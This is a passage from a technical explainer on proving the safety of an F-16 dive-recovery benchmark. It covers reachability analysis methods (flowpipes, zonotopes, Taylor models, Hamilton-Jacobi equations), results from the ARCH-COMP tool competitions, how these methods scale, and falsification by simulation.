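The next step can start from a smaller set, because the tool now only needs to enclose the states at the end of the interval. The crudest way to compute this set is to subtract the largest possible change from the lower end of the starting range and the smallest from the upper end. This gives 68.39 to 72.42 degrees, slightly wider than the original 4 degrees. The true range gets narrower, because a steeper dive turns toward the horizon faster. The crude calculation combines the steepest dive with the slowest turn, which no real trajectory does. Neher and colleagues point out that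 in Moore's direct method the enclosure grows wider at every step.

Linearization preserves the link between angle and turn rate. Near 72 degrees the tool replaces the curved equation with its tangent. If d is the difference from 72 degrees, then in degrees per second

dγ/dt = −16.03 − 0.057·d + e

The term e is the linearization error, the difference between the curve and its tangent. By Taylor's theorem, its size is at most half the largest second derivative times the square of the largest distance from 72 degrees. Within the guessed range that distance is 4 degrees, so e is at most about 0.003 degrees per second. The tool solves the linear part for the whole range at once, adds the largest effect e could have, and gets 68.41 to 72.39 degrees, which is narrower than the range it started from. It then repeats the procedure from this new set. The aircraft reaches level flight after about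 fifty steps.

Linearization error grows with the square of the distance from the linearization point, so a starting range ten times as wide produces roughly a hundred times the error. Geretti and colleagues describe these techniques as usually very sensitive to both the nonlinearity of the equations and the size of the starting set. Splitting the range in half cuts the error to about a quarter, but the tool must then compute two flowpipes. Splitting the ranges of all 16 variables in the F-16 benchmark this way would require 65,536 flowpipes.

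### What each kind of set can represent

With several variables, the linearized step becomes

next set = M·(current set) ⊕ E

The matrix M moves each state according to the linearized aircraft dynamics. The set E contains all possible errors and disturbances, and ⊕ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other. A computer cannot store an arbitrary set of states, so each tool uses a family of shapes that it can store and move. When the true set is not in that family, the tool has to enclose it in a larger set that is. The comparison by Althoff and colleagues shows where this happens for the main families.

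| Family | What it represents exactly | After a linear map | After a cut at a guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | a separate range for each variable | enlarged, unless the axes stay aligned | exact if the guard limits one variable |
| Zonotope | a box after any linear map, and sums of such shapes | exact | generally enlarged |
| Support function | any bounded convex set | exact | exact in principle, but with no direct formula |
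| Taylor model | a curved set given by polynomials, plus a box of errors | polynomial part exact, error box enlarged | generally enlarged |

A box cannot represent dependence between two variables. If the lower aircraft in a set are the faster ones, a box around the set also contains low, slow aircraft and high, fast ones.

A zonotope can record such a link if the link is linear. It consists of a center and a list of vectors called generators, and it contains every point you can reach from the center by adding each generator multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. To move a zonotope, the tool multiplies the center and generators by M. To add an error zonotope, it appends the new generators to the list. Storing a 16-dimensional box this way takes 272 numbers, while a list of its corners would have 65,536 entries of 16 numbers each.

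A support function gives how far a set extends in any given direction. For the direction straight down, it gives the lowest altitude in the set, which is all a tool needs to check the ground collision specification. The function's values in all directions describe a convex set completely. In practice the tool evaluates finitely many directions, and the flat faces perpendicular to them form a shape that encloses the set.

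Zonotopes and support functions describe convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. Aircraft motion does not preserve convexity. For example, aircraft that leave one point with headings spread over 60 degrees and fly straight for 10,000 feet end up on an arc. A convex set that contains the arc must also contain the chord between its ends, whose midpoint is 1,340 feet from the nearest aircraft.

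A Taylor model can match the curve of the arc because it writes each variable at a later time as a polynomial in the starting values, plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. With polynomials of degree three or lower, it matches this arc to within about 32 feet in each coordinate.

Taylor models also reduce an error that comes from arithmetic with ranges, which Neher and colleagues call the dependency problem. Their example is x/(1 + x), with x between 1 and 2. Its true values run from 1/2 to 2/3, but range arithmetic divides [1, 2] by [2, 3] and gives 1/3 to 1, because it treats the two occurrences of x as if they could differ. The F-16's equations repeat variables often, and the angle of attack alone appears many times in the Morelli polynomials. A Taylor model keeps x as a symbol, so both occurrences remain the same number.

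The problem still affects the interval part, which grows as calculations accumulate. Neher and colleagues multiply a Taylor model of eˣ, with an error interval 0.224 wide, by one of cos x, with an interval 0.010 wide. The product's interval, which also includes the higher powers of x, is 0.78 wide. They describe this as a simple bound that finer methods improve on.

### The wrapping effect

Even when the equations are linear and the arithmetic is exact, re-enclosing a set at every step can make the result too large to be useful. An undamped pendulum, for example, only rotates its states around a point in the plane of position and velocity. A square of starting states turns without changing size. After 45 degrees it stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it has √2 times the square's width and twice its area.

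If the tool stores sets as boxes, the next step has to start from this larger box, including the states in its corners that no real trajectory reaches. Each further 45-degree rotation and enclosure multiplies the width by √2 again. After eight steps the pendulum has completed one full turn and the true set is back where it started at its original size, but the computed box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide, with 256 times the area. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and Moore gave the classic example in the 1960s.

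Smaller time steps reduce the linearization error but make wrapping worse. A turn through an angle θ of up to 90 degrees widens the box by a factor of cos θ + sin θ.

| Turn per step | Steps in a full turn | Growth of the box's width over the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 4 | none |
| 45° | 8 | 16-fold |
| 10° | 36 | 199-fold |
| 1° | 360 | 480-fold |

As the steps shrink toward zero, the growth approaches e^(2π), about 535-fold. Aircraft states can rotate in this way too. After a disturbance in pitch, the angle of attack and the pitch rate oscillate out of phase, so a set of aircraft states rotates in the plane of these two variables. The controller normally damps this motion, but the computed set still grows unless the damping is stronger than the wrapping. If the oscillation shrinks by half in each cycle, a tool that uses boxes and takes eight steps per cycle still computes eightfold growth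 per cycle.

The wrapping effect disappears in the pendulum example if the tool uses zonotopes, because a rotated square is a zonotope, but it returns in longer calculations. Each step adds the generators of the error set E. If E is a box in 16 dimensions, a 15-second recovery computed in steps of 0.01 seconds collects 24,000 generators. To save time and memory, tools regularly replace the zonotope with a simpler one that encloses it, and each replacement wraps the set again. For linear systems, Althoff and colleagues avoid this by moving the starting set and the accumulated errors separately and adding them only at the end. This method requires M to be the same at every step, but M changes when a tool linearizes an aircraft's equations again at each step.

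Another remedy, which *Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* credits to Rudolf Lohner, is to rotate the coordinate axes with the set so that boxes drawn along them fit better. The tool also treats the spread of the starting states separately from the errors added at each step. Kyoko Makino and Martin Berz proposed a method for Taylor models called shrink wrapping, which is meant to absorb the error interval into the polynomial. *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited* (Bünger, 2017) gives examples that point to a flaw in their theorem and presents a corrected version. A tool that relied on the original theorem could have lost its guarantee even if its code was correct.

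### From "roll level" to "pull up"

A flowpipe also has to pass from one controller mode to the next, and in the benchmark's recovery the trajectories reach the "wings level" guard at different times. Suppose an aircraft starts at 3,600 to 3,700 feet in a 72-degree dive, banked between 0 and 45 degrees, and rolls at 90 degrees per second. From a 45-degree bank, it takes half a second to level its wings and falls 257 feet in that time.

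The tool therefore takes every segment of the rolling flowpipe that touches the guard and keeps only the part that satisfies it. With steps of a twentieth of a second, ten segments touch the guard, which gives ten starting sets for the pull-up. Each starting set produces its own flowpipe. If ten segments of each flowpipe cross the next guard, "nose above the horizon", the tool has a hundred sets to continue from. Althoff and colleagues call this growth state explosion.

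The common remedy is to merge the ten sets into one, but the merged set contains states that no aircraft reaches. If lift stays equal to the aircraft's weight during the roll, the aircraft that rolls for half a second ends the roll in a dive about one degree shallower. A box around all the sets at the guard covers altitudes from 3,343 to 3,700 feet and dive angles from 71 to 72 degrees, so one of its corners combines the lowest altitude with the steepest dive. An aircraft in that state would lose about 30 feet more in the pull-up than the real one at the same altitude. In the full model, the same kind of mismatch arises between every pair of the 16 variables. A merged shape that can slope, such as a zonotope, would avoid part of the error.

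The cut also adds error, because a slice of a zonotope is usually not a zonotope and the tool has to enclose it in one. Polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces, stay exact when a flat guard cuts them, but the computation needed to add an error set to them grows exponentially with the number of variables. Chen and Sankaranarayanan conclude that no known representation performs all the required operations efficiently. Curved guards are even harder, and tools such as Flow\* and Ariadne solve for the states that satisfy both the guard and the flowpipe's equations.

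Most simulators switch modes as soon as the guard becomes true, but most reachability tools allow the switch at any time while the guard is true and also follow the trajectories that don't switch. If the guard is "bank below 5 degrees", such a tool will include a trajectory in which the aircraft levels its wings and then dives into the ground without ever pulling up, so it would fail to prove that a safe model is safe. To prevent this, the modeler has to add a condition that the rolling mode cannot continue once the bank drops below 5 degrees.

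### The limits of exact answers

Better set shapes reduce these errors, but no algorithm can remove the need for approximation. Whether a hybrid system can reach a given state is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly, in a finite number of steps, for every such system. Chen and Sankaranarayanan cite a proof by Eugene Asarin, Oded Maler and Amir Pnueli that this is true even for systems with three variables in which the velocity is constant within each region of space and changes only at the borders. The problem is also undecidable for nonlinear equations without switching.

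The result rules out a universal algorithm, but a tool may still prove a given case of the F-16 benchmark safe. For some classes of systems, the question becomes decidable when the time span is limited, as it is in a 15-second recovery. Because of undecidability, practical tools can answer "unknown" as well as "safe" or "unsafe", which lets them remain sound without always reaching a verdict.

For smooth equations without guards, *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang, 2026) presents an algorithm that always finishes, provided that every trajectory from the starting box exists for the whole time span. Existing methods are correct if they finish, as Zhang observes, but researchers have rarely shown that they do. Zhang's algorithm covers the set of final states with many small boxes, none of which extends beyond that set by more than a tolerance the user chooses. The implementation uses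 twentieth-order Taylor expansions and so needs very smooth equations, which excludes the version of the F-16 model that interpolates in look-up tables.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A flowpipe follows one given controller forward from one set of starting states, while Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backward from the crash to find every state from which some control could still prevent it. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The analyst replaces the yes-or-no question of whether the system hits an obstacle with a number that measures how close it comes, solves an equation for the best achievable value of that number, and uses the solution to identify the safe states.

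For ground collision avoidance, the number can be the lowest altitude along a trajectory. The value function v(x, t) is the lowest altitude that results when the aircraft starts in state x at time t and flies until time 0, with the controls chosen to make that altitude as high as possible and the disturbances chosen to make it as low as possible. Time runs from a negative t up to 0, so a more negative t means a longer flight. The value function satisfies

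∂v/∂t + min{0, H} = 0, with v(x, 0) = altitude

H = max over controls a, min over disturbances b, of ∇v · f(x, a, b)

The function f is the aircraft's equations of motion, and ∇v lists how steeply v changes with each state variable. H is therefore the rate at which v would change along the trajectory if both sides made their best choices. The minimum with zero is there because a longer flight can lower the lowest altitude reached but never raise it, so climbing after hitting the ground does not undo the collision.

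The point-mass dive has a solution that can be checked by hand. If the pull is limited to five times the aircraft's weight, there is no disturbance, and the flight is long enough to complete the recovery, then v is the altitude minus the height lost in the hardest permitted pull-up. During that pull-up, the altitude and the height still to be lost both fall at the rate V·sin γ, so v stays constant and H is zero, as the equation requires. Any gentler pull makes v decrease, so the hardest pull gives the maximum. In the benchmark's 72-degree dive, v reaches zero at an altitude of about 1,440 feet, below which no permitted pull can prevent a crash.

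With disturbances, the calculation becomes a game between the control and the disturbance. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the disturbance a slight advantage by letting it react instantly to the control but not anticipate it. The guarantee must hold for the worst possible gust for the chosen control, even though real wind does not respond to the pilot. In the example, a downdraft of 30 feet per second throughout the five-second pull-up raises the lowest recoverable altitude by about 150 feet.

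The advantage disappears if swapping the order of the maximum and minimum in H doesn't change the result. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026) calls this the Isaacs condition. It holds whenever the controls and the disturbances enter the equations as separate, added terms, as the pull and the downdraft do here.

Where v is positive, some control keeps the aircraft above the ground against every permitted disturbance. The states where v is zero or negative form the backward reachable tube, which *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (Borquez, Peng and Bansal, 2026) defines as the states from which failure is certain regardless of the control. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) states that the safe states form the largest set within which some control can keep the system, and that this set contains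 every other such set. Therefore, no other approach can certify more states as recoverable with the same controls.

That set is the largest recoverable set over all permitted controls, whereas the benchmark tests one particular maneuver. An aircraft that starts inside the set might still crash if it flies a fixed roll and 5-g pull that begins a moment late. The set also depends on which controls the analyst permits. If the point mass may pull 9 g instead of 5, the height lost from a 72-degree dive drops from 1,440 to about 750 feet. An analyst can study a single maneuver by fixing the control in the equation instead of maximizing over it. The difference between the resulting set and the largest one shows how much later a better maneuver could begin, and so how many nuisance activations it might avoid.

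Hirsch and colleagues found that standard theorems about the zero level omitted some necessary conditions. In one of their examples, the disturbance can push left or right at full strength but cannot stay neutral, and the value is zero at some states from which the control can always avoid the obstacle. The usual theorem wrongly classifies those states as unsafe. Their corrected theorem requires, among other things, that the velocities available to the disturbance form a convex set. The issue affects only states exactly on the boundary, and they say it should not be of immediate concern to practitioners.

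Mode switches are easier to handle in this formulation than in a flowpipe. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems with Controlled and Forced Transitions* (Borquez, Peng et al., 2023) defines the value function for every mode as well as every state. When a rolling aircraft levels its wings, it takes the value that the pull-up mode assigns to the same state, so no sets need to be merged. Earlier methods repeatedly recomputed the unsafe set in each mode until it stopped changing.

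The equation is hard to solve. Analysts usually solve it on a grid of states, and each additional variable multiplies the number of grid points. The grid solution is also approximate. Its zero level can fall on either side of the true boundary, so without a separate bound on the numerical error, the computed safe set may include states from which the aircraft cannot recover.

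## How far reachability analysis scales toward a real aircraft

The flowpipe worked by hand for the point-mass dive had two variables, while the benchmark's F-16 has 16. Recent results show that the number of variables, the best-known obstacle to a proof about a realistic aircraft, is often not the main one. Computing time and accuracy also depend on how strong the nonlinearity is, how wide the starting set is, how long the run lasts, when the modes switch, and how close the trajectories come to violating the specification.

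### What 16 variables cost

Hamilton-Jacobi methods scale worst with additional variables because they store values on a grid. Fifty points per variable is fairly coarse, about one for every two degrees of dive angle. At that resolution and four bytes per value, a six-variable grid takes 62.5 gigabytes and a seven-variable grid takes 3.1 terabytes. *Reach-Avoid Differential game with Reachability Analysis for UAVs* (Bui, Monckton and Chen, 2025) puts the current limit at six or seven variables. The full 16-variable F-16 state would need about 1.5×10²⁷ points, or about 10²² without the three variables that are irrelevant over flat ground.

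A flowpipe takes much less memory because it covers only the states that the aircraft can reach from one starting set. A zonotope in 16 variables with 6,400 generators takes up less than a megabyte. The number of variables becomes a problem again when the flowpipe is too loose and the analyst has to split the starting set. Halving every side of a 16-dimensional box gives 65,536 boxes, and halving every side again gives 4.3 billion. If each box took 33 seconds, the first round would take 25 days on one machine and the second about 4,500 years.

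Only the uncertain quantities need splitting, though, and there may be far fewer of them than variables. The benchmark's case 3R has 16 variables, but only the starting altitude, the starting roll and the center of gravity are uncertain, so halving each range gives eight boxes. Case 3W has ten uncertain quantities, including the six aerodynamic coefficients. Halving all ten ranges gives 1,024 boxes, and halving them twice gives about a million.

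### Linear systems with thousands of variables

The number of variables can matter little when a system is linear. The effects of separate causes add up, so a tool can propagate each generator of a zonotope separately, with no linearization error however wide the set is.

Every year, developers of reachability tools run them on shared problems in a competition called ARCH-COMP. The 2026 report on linear systems, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026), includes a problem in which heat spreads through a block, with one variable for the temperature at each point of a three-dimensional mesh. The tool CORA took 1,193 seconds to bound the highest temperature at the block's center when the mesh had 125,000 variables. Neither participating tool solved the version with a million variables, for which the full matrix of the dynamics would fill eight terabytes.

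The heat problem has only one uncertain quantity, the starting temperature of the heated corner. A better test of general ability is a set of problems that the competition server generates at random, so that developers cannot tune their tools to them. The generator places the unsafe states close to the reachable set to make the proof difficult. CORA solved one such problem with 5,000 variables in 27 seconds and another with 100 variables in 37 seconds.

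Linear reachable sets take little enough computation to recalculate many times. In *Reachability-Based Design Optimization for Aircraft Maneuverability*, Nguyen, Orndorff and colleagues (2026) computed them for successive designs of a blended-wing-body aircraft, whose wing and fuselage merge into one shape. They linearized the motion because nonlinear reachability took too much computation to repeat inside a design program. In simulations of the nonlinear motion with a tracking controller, the optimized aircraft settled up to 57 percent faster with about 77 percent less control effort.

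Engineers can use a linear model in this way to compare designs near steady flight, but not to prove that an aircraft can recover from a steep dive. Near level flight, an aircraft's descent rate is roughly its speed times its dive angle in radians. For the benchmark's 72-degree dive at 540 feet per second, this approximation gives 679 feet per second, but the actual descent rate is 514.

### Nonlinear problems in 2025 and 2026

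*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) covers the same seven nonlinear problems as the previous edition. The table gives computing times in seconds for the three tools that solved most of them, with the 2025 result before the 2026 one. Time spans are in each model's own units unless stated otherwise.

| Problem | Variables | Time span | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
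|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey, with a circular guard | 2 | 3.64 | 8.8 / 9.6 | 23 / 21 | 1.2 / 1.6 |
| Chemical reaction, most difficult setting | 3 | 40 | 321 / 310 | 6,287 / 6,432 | 3,810 / 217 |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 4 | 200 minutes | 35 / 37 | 147 / 141 | 110 / 61 |
| Coupled oscillators | 5 | 7 | 526 / 571 | 990 / 1,028 | 1.5 / 0.4 |
| Enzyme activity, widest starting set | 7 | 20 | 242 / 248 | 1,942 / 1,820 | 5.1 / 0.9 |
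| Car following a planned path | 10 | length of the path | 150 / 152 | 357 / 573 | 168 / 32 |
| Power grid after a fault | 15 | 5 seconds | 311 / 299 | unsolved | unsolved |

Computation times do not rise steadily with the number of variables. In 2026, DynIbex needed an hour and 47 minutes for the three-variable chemical reaction model, although the starting state is known exactly. One reaction in the model is millions of times faster than another, so the tool had to take 147,066 very short steps. An F-16 recovery has a milder form of the same problem, because the pitch rate responds within a fraction of a second while the dive lasts many seconds.

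None of the three tools solved a problem in 2026 that it had failed to solve in 2025. JuliaReach became much faster on several problems because its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries and, for the chemical reaction, changed the settings partway through the run. These times also leave out the work of finding good settings. Developers often tune their tools to each competition problem, and Althoff and colleagues note that most users have neither the knowledge nor the time to do this.

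### Wide starting sets and unknown constants

The enzyme problem has seven variables, like the benchmark's medium tier. It comes in three versions that are nearly identical except for the width of the starting set, so it isolates the effect of that width. When every starting range became ten times as wide, CORA's time rose from 9.3 to 248 seconds, and it had to replace linearization with a polynomial approximation. DynIbex's time rose from 12 to 1,820 seconds, and it split the starting set 64 times.

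DynIbex also lost accuracy. In the widest case, one variable starts in a range 0.2 wide. By the end of the run, JuliaReach's enclosure of that variable had narrowed to 0.031, while DynIbex's had grown to 2.07, 67 times as wide. Both tools analyzed the same model, so nearly all the extra width came from over-approximation.

The 15-variable power grid looks like the nearest match to the full F-16, but its starting set is very small. The angle of each of its five generators spans 0.02 radians, or about 1.1 degrees, while the roll angle in case 3R of the F-16 benchmark spans 45 degrees. CORA's result therefore shows that a tool can handle about as many nonlinear variables as the F-16 has, but not that it can do so over such wide ranges.

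Unknown constants cause a different difficulty. In the coupled oscillators, the coupling strength is a constant somewhere between 1 and 3 that multiplies the difference between the oscillators' positions. For this system, CORA had to divide the starting set into 13 parts and place two artificial guards across the path of the trajectories to shrink the computed set as it passed through them. Geretti and colleagues write that the computed set would have exploded in size without these guards. The F-16's uncertain aerodynamic coefficients enter its equations in a similar way, multiplying functions of the state.

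JuliaReach solved the same problem in 0.4 seconds without splitting. Because two sound tools can differ this much, it is risky to conclude from one tool's failure that a problem can't be solved. For the F-16, an analyst would have to try several representations and settings before attributing a failure to the model.

### Long runs and uncertain switches

Longer runs are harder to verify because errors compound. Suppose a tool follows a 15-second recovery in steps of 0.01 seconds. If over-approximation widens the set by 0.1 percent per step, the final set is about 4.5 times too wide, which might still allow a proof. At 1 percent per step, it is about three million times too wide. A controller that strongly damps disturbances can cancel part of this growth, which is why the spacecraft problem can run for 200 simulated minutes without difficulty.

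Frequent control updates can also make a long run harder to verify. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem in which a neural network balances a pole on a cart, choosing a new action every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in a ten-second run. The model has only four variables, but CORA could prove the specification only after every side of the starting box was reduced to 40 percent of its length. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that each interaction between network and cart adds some over-approximation.

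Mode switches add surprisingly little computation when their timing is known. In the linear competition, a model of an electromechanical brake switches 1,001 times in 0.1 seconds of model time, and JuliaReach verified it in 0.1 seconds of computing time. Because the brake switches at fixed times, the whole set of states switches together and the tool has no guard crossings to merge.

Reachability analysis takes much longer when the timing of a maneuver is uncertain. In a linear model with four variables, a spacecraft approaches another and may abort its approach. When the abort happened exactly 120 minutes into the flight, CORA needed 11 seconds. When it could happen at any moment in the first 240 minutes, CORA needed 239 seconds, and JuliaReach, which had solved the fixed-time version in about one second, did not solve it. On the nonlinear version, the tool Ariadne never finished because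 the uncertain switch produced too many separate trajectories, which it cannot merge.

The F-16's recovery switches modes only a few times, but case 3R still takes a lot of computation because when the pull-up starts depends on the initial bank angle.

### Tables of wind-tunnel data

The competition's results give little indication of how the tools would handle tables of wind-tunnel data, because the dynamics in all seven nonlinear problems are formulas, mostly polynomials, sines and cosines. The tool PRoTECT, which joined in 2026, accepts only polynomials, so it could not represent the cosine in the car problem or the F-16's altitude equation.

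A flowpipe tool that treats every table edge as a guard may have to follow several versions of the dynamics at once. If a set of states straddles one edge in angle of attack and one in elevator, it lies in four cells of the F-16's pitching table, so the tool needs four versions of the pitch equation. Other tables have their own edges, and each additional edge the set straddles can double the number of versions.

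An alternative is to replace each table with a simple function plus an interval wide enough to contain every difference between the two. This keeps the method sound and removes the guards. However, the tool then has to include trajectories in which the aerodynamics change at every moment in any way the interval allows, including the worst case. A wider set of states also spans more of the table, which requires a wider interval, which makes the next set wider.

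### A 12-variable proof and a 4-variable failure

The neural-controller problems in the July 2026 competition show most clearly that dimension alone does not determine the outcome. The table gives CORA's results on three of them.

| Problem | Variables | Time span | Starting set | CORA's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 seconds | position and velocity each within ±0.4, all angles and rotation rates exactly zero | proved in 33 seconds |
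| Airplane | 12 | 2 seconds | three velocities and three angles, each from 0 to 1 | violation found in 7 seconds |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 seconds | 70 to 106 meters away along each axis, up to 0.28 meters per second along each axis | undecided after 95 seconds |

The quadrotor is a small four-rotor aircraft whose network must bring it to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 and hold it there. Its equations contain the same kinds of sines, cosines and products of rotation rates as the F-16's, but no angle of attack, because it has no wings. Only six of the 12 variables are initially uncertain, and the aircraft starts level and not rotating.

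This problem was much harder for other tools. CROWN-Reach, which combines bounds on the network with Taylor models of the vehicle, divided the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting box 100 times narrower in each of its six uncertain dimensions, or a trillionth of the original volume. CORA's 33-second result therefore reflects how well its polynomial zonotopes, which extend zonotopes to curved shapes, suit this problem.

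The airplane result is a counterexample, not a proof about a set of states. CORA first simulates random runs, and if one breaks the specification, it computes a narrow enclosure around that run to rule out numerical error as the cause. A violation was easy to find because the specification requires the three angles to stay between −1 and 1 radian, and the starting set already includes angles of exactly 1. JuliaReach started from the corner with the highest values and found that the airplane drifted too far sideways within 0.7 seconds. The model also leaves out aerodynamics. The network sets the forces and turning moments directly, and the mass and moments of inertia all equal one.

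The docking problem has linear dynamics, and its network has only two hidden layers. Its specification limits the spacecraft's speed to 0.2 meters per second plus a small allowance that grows with the distance to its target. CORA's simulations looked stable, but the reachable set it computed grew explosively. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, the only nonlinear one in their competition.

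The narrow speed margin may be a further reason. A spacecraft that starts 70 meters away along both axes is allowed to travel at up to 0.403 meters per second, and one that starts at full speed along both axes travels at 0.396. The margin is therefore less than 2 percent at the start, and the limit falls as the spacecraft approaches, so even a small over-approximation is enough to cross it. JuliaReach proved the specification in about seven seconds when the starting speeds were half as large, which left a margin of about 50 percent.

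Ground collision avoidance has the same difficulty, because a timely recovery clears the terrain buffer with no margin to spare. A proof that the aircraft never enters the buffer therefore has no room for over-approximation. It is more practical to prove that the aircraft never hits the ground, since that proof can use the whole height of the buffer. The buffer must then cover over-approximation in the computed sets as well as errors in navigation and terrain data.

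Different tools also fail on different problems. CORA could not settle whether a four-variable double pendulum was safe, while JuliaReach proved it safe with 72 boxes in 14 minutes and CROWN-Reach did so with 225 boxes in 67 seconds. Running several sound tools therefore gives a better chance of a proof, since a proof from any one of them is enough.

### Attempts on the F-16 model

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a sound proof of the benchmark's full 16-variable recovery. The competition reports on nonlinear systems and neural controllers do not include the F-16. In the nonlinear category, the tool developers choose the problems together and prefer to keep most of them from year to year, so the F-16's absence does not show that their tools would fail on it.

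The competition suggests that cases like 3Q are closest to provable. In 3Q, only the starting altitude and the center of gravity vary, and altitude affects the motion weakly, mainly through air density. A sound tool would need to follow 16 variables, but their initial spread would be small and the mode switches nearly simultaneous. Using the polynomial version of the aerodynamics would also avoid most of the table edges. Case 3S is much harder to prove because its range of pitch angles includes straight down, where the equations divide by zero. An analyst would first have to rewrite the aircraft's orientation in coordinates that avoid this.

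Several methods need only a simulator, not the equations, so they can handle the F-16 code as it is, but their guarantees are weaker. DryVR, a tool from Sayan Mitra's group at Illinois, simulates a run from the center of the starting set and several from random states nearby. From these runs it learns a bound on how quickly neighboring trajectories separate, then uses that bound to widen the central run.

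In the point-mass example, the aircraft loses about 1,440 feet in a 5-g pull-up from a 72-degree dive. Runs from nearby angles would suggest that each additional degree costs at most 33 feet. For starting angles from 70 to 74 degrees, the tool would therefore widen the 72-degree result by 66 feet in each direction and report a loss of no more than about 1,510 feet. The true worst case is 1,508 feet, so the bound is correct and tight.

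The bound holds only with a certain probability, because the tool infers it from samples. If a few starting states make the aircraft roll the long way round and the sampled runs miss them, the learned bound will be too small for those states. NeuReach, a later tool from the same group, trains a neural network to predict the reachable set for any starting set in a family. Its guarantee is also probabilistic, so neither method is sound.

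Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error in simulation, can handle larger systems than reachability analysis but offers less assurance. Oswin So and Chuchu Fan (2023) trained a controller for a simulated F-16 with 17 state variables to reach a target region while avoiding unsafe states. Their controllers were at least as safe as those from existing methods and reached the target from a larger region of starting states. These results come from simulated runs, so they give no guarantee for states that weren't simulated. The study also trained a new controller, whereas the benchmark problem is to determine whether one fixed recovery works.

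### What the remedies give up

**Decomposition** divides a large system into smaller ones. Bui, Monckton and Chen needed to compute how one drone can intercept another in three dimensions. A standard quadrotor model has 12 variables, so two drones have 24. They replaced the defender with a six-variable model that follows velocity commands, and the attacker with a three-variable model that can change velocity instantly, an advantage a real attacker lacks. They then split the nine remaining variables into a horizontal game with six and a vertical game with three, each small enough to solve on a grid. They also proved conditions under which winning both games guarantees a capture.

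The guarantee applies to simplified drones, whose rotation the model leaves out. The split also requires that a drone can change its vertical and horizontal velocity separately. A diving fighter cannot do this, because the same lift turns it sideways or upward depending on its bank. A model that separated the two motions would leave out the reason for rolling level before pulling up.

Separating the F-16's up-and-down motion from its sideways motion is more natural, since the benchmark's own controller does so. The analyst could then treat each motion's effect on the other as a bounded disturbance. In the benchmark's pitch equation, when the aircraft rolls at 90 degrees per second and yaws at 10, its pitch rate rises by about 15 degrees per second every second. If the roll lasts half a second and the controller does not respond, the nose moves by almost 2 degrees. As a disturbance, this effect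 could push the nose either way at any moment, so the computed set would have to include both directions, although the real aircraft moves in only one.

CORA's solution to the power grid problem avoids this loss. It propagates the set of all 15 variables together and uses two subsystems only to bound the linearization error, the step that takes the most computation. The method remains sound and keeps the links between variables, but someone who understands the system has to choose a good division. For an aircraft, the conventional separation of up-and-down from sideways motion is an obvious candidate.

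Polynomial fits such as the benchmark's Morelli version remove the table edges and suit Taylor models well. A proof then applies only to the fit, which itself approximates wind-tunnel measurements. To extend the proof to the tables, the analyst has to find the largest difference between the fit and the tables over the whole flight range and include it as a disturbance. The fit must also remain valid for every state in the computed set, including states no real aircraft reaches. If an over-approximated set extends beyond the fit's range, the polynomial's errors there may make the set grow rapidly.

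**Splitting the starting set** into boxes preserves soundness because the boxes together cover the whole set. Each box needs its own proof, so the work spreads easily over many computers. Splitting helps most when a few quantities cause most of the error, as with the roll angle in case 3R. Dividing 45 degrees of roll into 45 slices is feasible and also reduces the spread in pull start times within each slice. Splitting cannot help if the model is actually unsafe, and the effort grows without limit as the boxes approach the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

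**Learned value functions** replace the Hamilton-Jacobi grid with a neural network. DeepReach, a method by Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin, trains the network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at randomly chosen states and times. Its memory use depends on the complexity of the value function instead of the number of grid points, which makes problems with ten or more variables feasible. For the F-16, the network could estimate the lowest altitude reached in the best recovery from any state.

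The network satisfies the equation only approximately, and training errors can make an unrecoverable state look safe, so analysts check the result afterwards. One method draws random states that the network labels safe, simulates the recovery from each, and raises the safety threshold until all the simulated recoveries succeed. If the threshold had to rise by 200 feet, an aircraft descending at 514 feet per second would start its recovery about 0.4 seconds earlier in every such dive, which would cause more nuisance activations.

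A check of this kind gives a statistical guarantee. If 3,000 random states all lead to safe recoveries, the analyst can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.1 percent of the region labeled safe is unsafe. In 16 dimensions, a box that spans 65 percent of the range of every variable makes up only 0.1 percent of the volume, so the unsafe states that the samples missed could still cover wide ranges of speed, bank and dive angle. A sound check would have to prove that the network's error stays within a bound at every state. That requires covering the whole region with boxes, and their number grows with the dimension just as the number of grid points did.

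## Searching for crashes in simulation

When a reachability tool fails to prove a recovery safe, either its computed set of reachable states is too large or the modeled aircraft can crash. Falsification, an automated search for a simulated run that violates the specification, can confirm that it can crash. It needs only a simulator, so it works on the F-16 model without removing any of the model's tables or mode switches. A search that finds no crash does not prove the recovery safe.

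### Turning pass or fail into a number

If crashes are rare, nearly every simulation passes, and a list of passes gives a search no direction. Falsification tools therefore give each run a robustness value, which measures how far the run was from breaking the specification. For "altitude stays above zero for 15 seconds", the robustness is the lowest altitude reached:

ρ = minimum of altitude(t) over t from 0 to 15 seconds

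A negative ρ means a crash. The model represents the ground only as an altitude, so the simulated aircraft keeps flying below it, and ρ also measures by how much the recovery failed.

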